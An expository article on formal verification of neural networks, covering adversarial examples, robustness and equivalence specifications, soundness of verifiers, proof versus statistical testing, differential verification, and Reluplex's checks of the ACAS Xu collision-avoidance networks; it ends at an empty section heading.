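# Robustness verification of neural networks for safety, and the place of differential verification

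## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a given set. A proof covers the whole set, even when it is infinite, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are run. Researchers most often prove robustness, which means roughly that a small change to an input does not change the output. A related technique, differential verification, bounds how much two computations can differ. For example, it can be used to show that a smaller copy of a network behaves like the original.

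Researchers have run an annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Manino (2026) reports in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* that the competition's networks range from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. He counts 13 benchmarks on the robustness of classifiers and five on the next most common kind of property.

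### Networks, scores and labels

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer applies an affine map to a list of numbers, multiplying them by weights and adding constants, then passes each result through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer often has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and constants, and verification starts once they are fixed.

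Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (0, 1), the first layer gives 1 and 0, the second also gives 1 and 0, and the outputs are 1 and −2.

In a classifier, each output is the raw score of one class, and the class with the highest score is the label. If the little network is a classifier, its label for (0, 1) is class 1. Many classifiers also turn the scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^(yᵢ) by the sum of e^(yⱼ) over all classes j. Scores of 1 and −2 give class 1 a confidence of about 95%. This confidence equals the probability that the label is correct only if the network is well calibrated, which ordinary training does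 not guarantee.

ReLUs make a network hard to reason about. Without them, the layers would collapse into a single affine map. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the network can compute a different affine map in each. Four ReLUs give at most 16 cases, but a few hundred give far too many to list.

### Adversarial examples

Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate on images it did not see in training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this rate can fail to reveal how easily small changes to an image mislead the classifier. Starting from a correctly classified image, they used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, in every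 network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

One of their networks, which classified handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.64%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images. The changes found by search were smaller, 0.058 on average, and caused an error on every image.

A single weighted sum is enough to explain the gap between random noise and a deliberate attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a sum over n inputs whose weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by r, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by r·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than r. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, and its expected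 effect is zero.

One attack on neural networks moves each pixel of an image one fixed step in the direction that raises the network's error. With a step of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits, one classifier mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped. Training on attacked images cut the error to 17.9%, but that figure measures resistance only to this attack, and somebody may find a stronger one.

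Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the safety worry with a dashboard camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the label from a red traffic light to a green one. They concede that the example is arguably artificial. Theorists have kept studying how widespread the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the claim in its title about convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

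### Specifications and counterexamples

Proving that a neural network has no bad inputs requires an exact definition of "bad". A specification provides one through a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Manino writes the general form as "for all x in In, f(x) in Out", where f is the function the network computes.

The little network meets this specification: for every pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), the first score, y₁, is at least as high as the second, y₂. Both z₃ and z₄ are outputs of ReLUs, so they cannot be negative, and therefore y₁ − y₂ = 3z₃ + z₄ is never below zero. This proves the specification for every input without running the network on any of them.

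The statement becomes false if we replace "at least as high as" with "strictly higher than". At (−1, 0), both ReLUs in the first layer output zero, all later values are also zero, and the scores tie. This input is a counterexample, meaning an input in the allowed set whose output violates the condition.

In practice, the network is stored in one file and the specification in another, written in a language called VNN-LIB. A typical specification gives a lower and an upper bound for each input, followed by a condition on the outputs such as Y0 ≤ Y1 (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). The tools in the VNN-COMP competition read this file as the description of a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool refutes the property by finding an input that satisfies every line, and proves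 it by showing that no such input exists. For a classifier of the ten digits, the output condition therefore lists nine alternatives, one for each wrong label.

The first version of the language could describe only one network at a time. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into a single file, which differed from the two files that would be deployed. Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues formalise, allows several networks in one specification.

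### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns one of three results: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or unknown. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

The small network shows why a verifier may answer "unknown" to a true claim, such as that y₁ never exceeds 7 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A fast method tracks only the range of each number. Since z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2, it bounds z₃ by 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, which is too high to settle the claim. The true maximum is 6, because z₁ and z₂ reach 2 only at different inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1). A verifier that stops here is sound but incomplete. A complete verifier would continue, for instance by splitting the input square at x₂ = 0. The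 same arithmetic then bounds z₃ by 5 in the upper half and by 7 in the lower half, which proves the claim.

The cutting can take a very long time. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) notes that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm for NP-complete problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Complete verifiers therefore often run out of time before they reach an answer.

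For safety, a wrong "proved" is much worse than no answer, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct result earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. A claimed proof cannot be checked as simply, so the tool that reports a violation has to supply the evidence.

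### Proof, probability and test

The claim that y₁ is strictly higher than y₂ fails whenever x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, a region that covers a quarter of the square between −1 and 1. Random testing would expose the failure quickly, since the probability that ten random inputs all miss this region is about 6%. Testing is less reliable when the bad region is small. If the region makes up a share q of the inputs, N independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−qN).

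A tester who draws 3,000 random inputs and sees no failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one input in a thousand fails. If one in a thousand did fail, the chance of seeing no failure would be about e^(−3), or 0.05. This probabilistic guarantee requires drawing the tests from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and it allows for failures below the stated share. If the tester picks the 3,000 inputs by hand, the result covers only those inputs. A proof rules out failure for every input in the set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe an intermediate kind of result, quantitative verification, which computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property; the quarter above is a small example.

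The share q is almost irrelevant when there is an attacker, who needs only one bad input and can search for it. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. A tester also cannot try every input. Each digit image in the Szegedy experiments has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel can only keep its value or shift by one grey level in a fixed direction, a single image has 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10²³⁶.

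### Three billion hours without a failure

When no attacker is involved, the argument for proof depends on how rare failures must be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote the best-known requirement, which is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation in civil transport aircraft. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but they see no good reason to exempt software when other risks are quantified. The figure is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure from this system alone, and each aircraft has many systems.

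The classic account of what it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing is by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their model failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, so a system runs for t hours without failure with probability e^(−λt). If the true rate were 10⁻⁹ or worse, this probability would be at most e^(−t/10⁹). To rule that out with 95% confidence, t must be large enough to push the probability down to 0.05:

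t = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 34 years, and a single failure would invalidate the claim. Butler and Finelli use a stricter example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 1.14 million years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a figure of the same order by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore have already seen a billion.

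A neural network can be tested faster than real time, so it may seem easier to test. At ten inputs a second, 3 billion hours amount to about 10¹⁴ inputs. Manino gives a size of 13,000 parameters for a benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance. A network of that size needs roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations per input, so a graphics processor doing ten trillion operations a second would process all the inputs in a little over three days.

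For small networks, the main obstacle is a shortage of realistic test material, not computing time. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of operational use, and Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct. No airline has records of 10¹⁴ independent situations with a verdict on each. A simulator can generate them, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

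IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, contains the same tension. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that part 3 lists probabilistic testing as highly recommended for validating software at the strictest safety level, while part 7 warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### The limits of a proof

A proof requires no waiting time, but it covers only the stated property, on the stated inputs, for a mathematical model of the network. The property can fail outside those inputs. In the little network, for example, y₁ stays below 7 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, but it is 12 at (2, −2).

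Choosing the property to prove is often the hardest part. Nobody can define a pedestrian as a condition on pixels, and Teuber and colleagues call the problem of specifying what a network should do "at most partially solved". Robustness and equivalence are popular partly because they don't require a definition of the right answer. Robustness compares a network's outputs on nearby inputs, and equivalence compares a network's output with an older network's output on the same input. As a result, a network that gives the same wrong label throughout a region is perfectly robust there.

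The mathematical model is another weak point. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often treat networks as functions on real numbers, although computers round the numbers at every step when running them. Littlewood and Strigini made the more general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. Programs that produce proofs can also contain errors, and an engineer who discovers that a proof was wrong learns nothing from this about the actual failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no such problem yet existed.

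A correct proof does not by itself give a failure rate. If a verifier has proved that a network meets its specification on a set D, the network can fail only on inputs outside D, so the probability of failure per input is at most the probability that an input falls outside D. If one input in a thousand does, the proof guarantees only a failure probability of at most one in a thousand. At ten inputs a second, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way would require inputs outside D to be rarer than about 3 in 10¹⁴. Unless D contains every input the system can physically receive, confirming that by observing the system in operation would take 3 billion hours.

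## How robustness and equivalence differ

Local robustness compares a network's outputs near one chosen input, and global robustness compares its outputs on any two inputs that are close together. Equivalence can require two networks to give nearly the same scores, or only the same label. A proof of one of these properties generally does not establish the others, as an example with two very small networks can show.

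Each network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and computes scores for two classes. The reference network f, the original that engineers have already examined, computes

f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(1 − x)).

Its copy g is the same except that compression has reduced one weight from 1 to 0.9:

g(x) = (ReLU(0.9x), ReLU(1 − x)).

Every ReLU input is nonnegative on this interval, so the scores are x and 1 − x for the reference, and 0.9x and 1 − x for the copy. The reference switches from class 2 to class 1 at x = 0.5, and the copy does so at x = 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

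### The four definitions

A network f is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius r, if every input within r of x₀ gets the same label as x₀:

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, then label f(x) = label f(x₀).

The bars stand for a distance, often the largest change to any single input number. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property in the field. Both small networks are locally robust at 0.7 with r = 0.1, because the first score stays above the second for every input between 0.6 and 0.8. The lead is 2x − 1 in the reference (at least 0.2) and 1.9x − 1 in the copy (at least 0.14).

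Global robustness has no chosen centre. It covers every pair of nearby inputs in a region D:

for all x, x′ in D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, then label f(x) = label f(x′).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compare scores instead of labels and require each score to differ by less than a tolerance t between the two inputs. With r = 0.1, both small networks satisfy this for any t above 0.1, because moving x by 0.1 moves each score by at most 0.1. This version also suits networks that output a control command. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of adaptive cruise control, which should not act very differently in similar situations. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of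 global robustness, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

Equivalence involves a second network. Two networks f and g are ε-equivalent on D if their scores always differ by less than ε:

for all x in D and every class i: |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| < ε.

They are top-1 equivalent on D if they always give the same label:

for all x in D: label f(x) = label g(x).

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend ε-equivalence for networks that predict a quantity and top-1 equivalence for classifiers.

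### Close scores and equal labels

The small reference network and its copy differ only in their first score, by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 on the whole interval. They are therefore ε-equivalent there for every ε above 0.1. However, they are not top-1 equivalent, because they predict different classes for every input between 0.5 and about 0.526. At x = 0.51, for example, the reference's scores are 0.51 and 0.49, so it predicts class 1, while the copy's scores are 0.459 and 0.49, so it predicts class 2.

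A smaller tolerance narrows the strip of disagreement but does not remove it. If compression had changed the weight to 0.999, the scores would differ by at most 0.001, but the labels would still disagree for inputs between 0.5 and about 0.50025. Whenever the reference has a decision boundary inside the region, any tolerance above zero allows a copy with a slightly shifted boundary.

Equal labels do not imply close scores either. Multiplying both of the reference's scores by ten gives a network with scores 10x and 10 − 10x, which picks the same label as the reference everywhere. At x = 1 its first score is 10 and the reference's is 1, so the two are ε-equivalent only for ε above 9. This difference matters if another part of the system uses the softmax confidence. At x = 0.6 the confidence in class 1 is about 55% for the reference and about 88% for the multiplied network. A rule that sends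 every case below 80% to a human operator would send this case under the reference but not under the multiplied network, even though the two are top-1 equivalent.

Neither robustness nor equivalence implies the other. A network that outputs class 2 for every input is robust everywhere, but its output differs from the reference's on half the interval. Conversely, two identical copies of a fragile network are equivalent.

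### Properties of two runs

Local robustness involves two inputs, x₀ and x, but x₀ is fixed. A verifier can therefore run the network once on x₀, record the label, and then check a condition that applies to each run separately. For the reference input x₀ = 0.7, the first score must exceed the second for every x between 0.6 and 0.8, so a single x in that range where it does not is enough to disprove robustness.

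Global robustness fixes neither input, and a counterexample is a pair of runs. For example, an output of class 1 at 0.51 is a fault only in combination with an output of class 2 at 0.49. Equivalence has only one free input, but it also concerns two runs, one through each network. Properties like these are relational. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) call any property that relates several runs a hyperproperty, and one that a pair of runs can refute a 2-safety property. Their other example is global fairness, which requires that two people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender, but are otherwise nearly alike, get the same decision.

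To decide a relational property, a verifier has to track which outputs belong to the same input, because knowing every output each network can produce is not enough. For inputs from 0 to 1, the copy's first score takes every value from 0 to 0.9. The first score of a different network, ReLU(0.9(1 − x)), takes the same values in reverse order. At x = 1, the copy's score differs from the reference's by 0.1, while the reversed score differs from the reference's by 1.

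The standard solution is to treat both runs as one larger computation. For global robustness, a tool places two copies of the network side by side and feeds x to one and x′ to the other. For equivalence, it places the two different networks side by side and feeds x to both. The relational property then becomes an ordinary specification of the combined network, which has twice as many neurons.

Katz and colleagues explain why global robustness was much harder to prove than local robustness. Besides the doubling, the region is larger, so more ReLUs are unstable, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive, and the verifier has to consider both cases. Their tool could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen, and the gap has persisted. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale,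 Teuber and colleagues, June 2026) put the previous limit for a confidence-based form of global robustness at 15 ReLU neurons and reported proofs for networks with up to 500.

### Global robustness at a decision boundary

Global robustness, if defined by labels with no further conditions, is impossible for almost any useful classifier. Suppose a region is connected, so that we can travel between any two of its points without leaving it, and contains an input a of one class and an input b of another. We can then go from a to b within the region in steps no longer than r. Because a and b have different labels, at least one step must change the label, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample to robustness.

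In the reference, the label changes between 0.46 and 0.54 on a walk from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.08. If r is smaller, the same argument works with shorter steps. It doesn't depend on ReLUs or training, so it also applies to a perfect classifier, or to a person who sorts a continuous range of images into two piles.

The argument fails if the region has a gap wider than r around the boundary. On the inputs from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, the reference is globally robust with r = 0.1, since two inputs within 0.1 of each other always lie on the same side of the gap. The copy is also globally robust on these inputs, and the two networks are top-1 equivalent on them because the strip where they disagree lies inside the gap. In a network with hundreds of input variables, nobody can mark out the gap by hand. One option is to define it as the inputs on which the network's confidence is low.

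Another option is to let the network abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) requires only that two inputs within r of each other never get different classes, though either may get no answer. The method needs an upper bound Kᵢ on how much the score of each class i can change per unit of distance in the input. If class j has the highest score and the input moves by at most s, that score can fall by at most Kⱼs and the score of any other class i can rise by at most Kᵢs. The network answers only if the score of class j exceeds that of every other class i by more than (Kⱼ + Kᵢ)s, so each answer is locally robust with radius s.

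Setting s to r/2 makes the network globally robust with radius r. If two inputs within r of each other both get an answer, the point halfway between them is within r/2 of each, so its label must match both of theirs, and their labels must be the same. In the small reference, both scores change at rate 1, so with r = 0.1 it abstains when its lead is 0.1 or less, which happens for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55. A network that always abstains would also meet the requirement, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of inputs that get a correct answer.

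Katz and colleagues' score-based version avoids the boundary problem differently. Near 0.5, the reference's scores change smoothly, and a change of label there involves only a small change in each score. However, a proof about scores does not by itself rule out a change of label.

### Carrying a certificate over to the copy

Although ε-equivalence does not guarantee equal labels in general, it does so wherever the reference wins by enough. Suppose that a verifier has shown that class j wins throughout a region in the reference, with a margin of at least m. Then for every input x in the region and every other class i,

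fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) ≥ m.

Suppose also that each score of the copy differs from the reference's by at most ε in that region. In the worst case, the copy's winning score is lower by ε and the rival's is higher by ε:

gⱼ(x) ≥ fⱼ(x) − ε and gᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x) + ε.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

gⱼ(x) − gᵢ(x) ≥ m − 2ε.

If 2ε is below m, the right-hand side is positive and the copy also predicts class j. The proof of local robustness for the reference therefore holds for the copy, so the copy needs no separate robustness check.

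Between 0.6 and 0.8, the reference's smallest margin is 0.2, at x = 0.6, and the largest difference between the scores is 0.08, at x = 0.8. Since 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 is below 0.2, the certificate carries over. The difference has to be bounded on this region specifically. The bound for the whole interval, 0.1, is too loose because 2 × 0.1 equals the margin of 0.2.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees the copy a margin of 0.04, but the true minimum is 0.14. Part of the gap comes from combining the smallest margin with the largest difference, which occur at opposite ends of the region. The rest comes from assuming that both scores change, when only the first does. Around 0.7, the argument therefore carries certificates over only for radii up to about 0.118, although the copy is robust up to about 0.174. Bounding the change in the margin directly, instead of the change in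 each score, raises the 0.118 to about 0.157. Leino and colleagues improve their method in the same way, by bounding how fast the lead can change.

Certificates can also be transferred in the opposite direction, from a small network to a large one, because the difference between two networks is symmetric. An engineer could prove a margin on the small network, bound its difference from the large one, and conclude that the large one gives the same label. Teuber and colleagues mentioned this kind of use in 2021, noting that equivalence with another network can help when many verification tasks on a large network would take too much computation.

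A similar calculation works for global robustness of scores. If the reference's scores change by less than t between nearby inputs, and the copy's scores stay within ε of the reference's, then the copy's scores change by less than t + 2ε. The bound includes 2ε because the two networks' scores can differ by up to ε at each input.

### What each goal takes for granted

A network can be robust and wrong, so using a proof of local robustness as evidence of safety also requires assuming that the label at the centre is right and that every input within r should have the same label. Researchers can usually check the first assumption by taking the centre from a labelled test set.

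The second depends on r. Suppose that, in the small example, only inputs of 0.65 or more truly belong to class 1. The reference's label at 0.7 is then right, and the proof with r = 0.1 is valid, but the proof guarantees a wrong label for every input from 0.6 to just below 0.65.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this problem in a published network for recognizing handwritten digits. A verifier had certified that, for 87% of the test images, the network would output the correct digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit. Their program took an image, found the closest image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like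 it. They also altered some images by hand, and asked several people to label the results.

People gave a new label to 88% of the images changed by hand and 37% of those changed automatically. The certified network agreed with people on 12% of the images changed by hand and 60% of those changed automatically. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label on images that people now read as another digit.

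A smaller radius reduces the problem. With a limit of 0.3, the hand-made changes altered the labels people gave in 26% of cases. But a radius that is safe for one image may be too large for another, and harmless changes, such as shifting the whole image, can fall outside both radii. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a perfect classifier as a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer than inputs of another class. Such a distance would let one label any new input by copying its nearest neighbour's label. They expect the same conflict in photographs once networks can withstand comparably large changes, which none could in 2020.

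Local robustness also does not cover inputs outside the chosen neighbourhoods. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes the usual practice as "data as specification" and reports that the verified regions are too small to cover the inputs in a test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the practice "extremely overfitted". Both papers propose defining the allowed inputs by which neurons they switch on or off, since inputs of the same class tend to produce similar patterns even when they are far apart. The 2022 paper verified a region defined this way that contained 84% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This region is much larger, but the network's own behaviour determines where it lies, so the proof still depends on someone checking that the inputs inside it belong together.

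Equivalence needs neither labels nor a radius, because the copy is compared with the reference instead. If the copy is top-1 equivalent to the reference on a region that contains every test image, the two have the same test error, and any other evidence about the labels the reference assigns in that region also applies to the copy.

An equivalent copy also makes every labelling mistake the reference makes. If class 1 truly begins at 0.65, the reference mislabels everything between 0.5 and 0.65, and so does an equivalent copy. If class 1 begins at 0.526, the small copy is right wherever the two disagree, but a verifier would still report a violation. A counterexample to equivalence shows that the label has changed, but someone still has to determine which network is wrong. A copy with the same labels everywhere also has the same adversarial examples as the reference.

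In practice, complete agreement over a large region is too strict a requirement. Teuber and colleagues (2024) point out that pruning, which removes weights from a network, inevitably changes its behaviour somewhere. Proofs of top-1 equivalence had therefore mostly covered small neighbourhoods of chosen data points. These proofs face the same objection as local robustness, that the neighbourhoods may not be meaningful for the task.

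### Differential verification is a technique

Differential verification is a way of proving properties, not one of the four properties itself. A tool tracks bounds on the difference between two computations layer by layer. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) developed it in *ReluDiff* to prove ε-equivalence between networks with the same structure and slightly different weights, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights.

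In the small example, the reference's first score lies between 0 and 1 and the copy's between 0 and 0.9. A tool that uses only these ranges must allow for a difference anywhere from −0.9 to 1, although the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1. In an even simpler case, Paulsen and colleagues used existing tools to try to prove that a network agrees with an identical copy of itself. One complete tool ran out of time after several hours, and an incomplete one could not prove it. Their own tool, which tracked the difference directly, needed less than a second.

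Researchers have since applied differential verification to properties other than equivalence. In an equivalence proof, the two computations start from the same input and diverge because the weights differ. In Athavale and colleagues' 2026 paper on global robustness, the weights are the same and the inputs differ by up to r. Fukuda and colleagues also track differences between two runs of one network. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses difference bounds to limit how far a network deviates from the original when polynomials replace its activation functions so that it can run on encrypted data.

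Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that differential verification brought no benefit for top-1 equivalence. The certificate argument suggests this is because a bound of ε on the difference guarantees matching labels only where the reference network's margin is above 2ε, while top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the margin is close to zero. Requiring a minimum confidence from the reference network excludes those inputs and makes difference bounds useful again.

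ε-equivalence does not require differential verification either. The method Teuber and colleagues published in 2021 passes a set of inputs through each network in turn and compares the outputs. It can handle networks with different structures, which the original differential tools cannot. For two networks whose weights differ only by rounding, Teuber and colleagues recommend the differential tools.

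## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving safety rules

Robustness and equivalence can be checked without knowing the right output. In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can partly specify the right output. For example, a system should never report that all is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead. A verifier can check such a rule for every position and speed in a given range. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten rules on an early prototype.

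### From a lookup table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of other aircraft on a collision course. The designers of its planned successor, ACAS X, treat an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and compute good advice for each situation in advance. ACAS Xu, the unmanned variant, stores its advice on horizontal turns in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns because certified avionics hardware has limited memory. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to replace the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

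The table uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advice. Each network covers one combination of the last two quantities and takes the other five as inputs. Nine values for the time and five possible pieces of advice make 45 combinations.

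Each network has five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the option with the lowest score, whereas a classifier chooses the highest. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total, and 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks need about 2.4 megabytes.

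Engineers had tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were a random sample of real encounters and none failed, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than two in a million encounters would fail. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs and may give wrong advice between the tested points.

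### How Reluplex works

Reluplex checks a rule by searching for a counterexample. Suppose the rule is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex searches the input ranges that describe this situation for an input where the network's equations give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

All of these constraints except the ReLUs are linear, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve linear constraints efficiently. It gives every variable a provisional value and then corrects the values that are out of bounds. The equations define some variables in terms of the others, so the algorithm can directly change only the independent ones. When a dependent variable is out of bounds, the algorithm rearranges the equations to make that variable independent (a step called a pivot) and then changes it. If no independent variable can move in the direction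 needed to correct a dependent one without leaving its own bounds, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex adds the ReLUs by treating the input and output of each as two separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. A small example network in the paper has one input x and two ReLUs, whose inputs are p = x and q = −x. Their outputs are P and Q, and the network's output is y = P + Q. We want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

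1. All variables start at 0. This is too low for y, so the algorithm sets y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals P + Q, so the algorithm raises P to 0.5. All linear constraints hold, but P is 0.5 while p is 0, which violates the first ReLU.
3. The algorithm repairs this ReLU by raising p to 0.5. Since p must equal x, it also raises x to 0.5.
4. Since q must equal −x, it lowers q to −0.5. The second ReLU then requires Q to be 0, which it already is.

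Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The algorithm never had to consider separately whether each ReLU was on or off.

Proving that no solution exists usually takes more work. Suppose x lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and y must be at least 0.5. This is impossible because y is the absolute value of x. Bounds on the individual variables don't prove it, since P and Q can each reach 0.4, which would allow their sum, y, to reach 0.8. Reluplex then splits the problem on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so Q is 0 and y is at most 0.4. If it is off, P is 0 and y is again at most 0.4. Both cases contradict the requirement, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on the second ReLU.

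The method's efficiency depends on avoiding splits. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often produced bounds tight enough to settle the rest. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, the algorithm also undoes all later splits at once, without exploring their other cases.

General-purpose solvers fared much worse than Reluplex. The researchers tested five of them on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit on each query. The best, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three within about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split a query into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

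### Which rules held

Each of the 10 rules applied to between 1 and 45 networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the rule in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
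| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 each | holds for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
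| Three further rules on consistent advice within a region | 1 each | all hold | 83 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Proving one of the two rules about an intruder directly ahead took about five minutes per network, while one of the consistency rules took 50 hours on a single network.

The 35 violations of the second rule did not lead to a repair. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so a network that has advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. The researchers accepted this behaviour, so the rule was wrong. A wrong rule can go unnoticed if the networks satisfy it, because a successful proof produces no example for an engineer to examine.

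Some of the proved rules also guarantee less than they may seem to. For a distant, slow intruder, the rule guarantees only that the score for "clear of conflict" is below a threshold. The network advises the option with the lowest score, so the rule does not rule out an unnecessary turn, which could score lower still. For an intruder directly ahead, the rule excludes one wrong answer but does not specify which way to turn.

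The proofs also depend on rounded arithmetic. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would have made the pivots at least ten times slower. The program therefore used floating-point numbers, checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

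### The same networks in 2026

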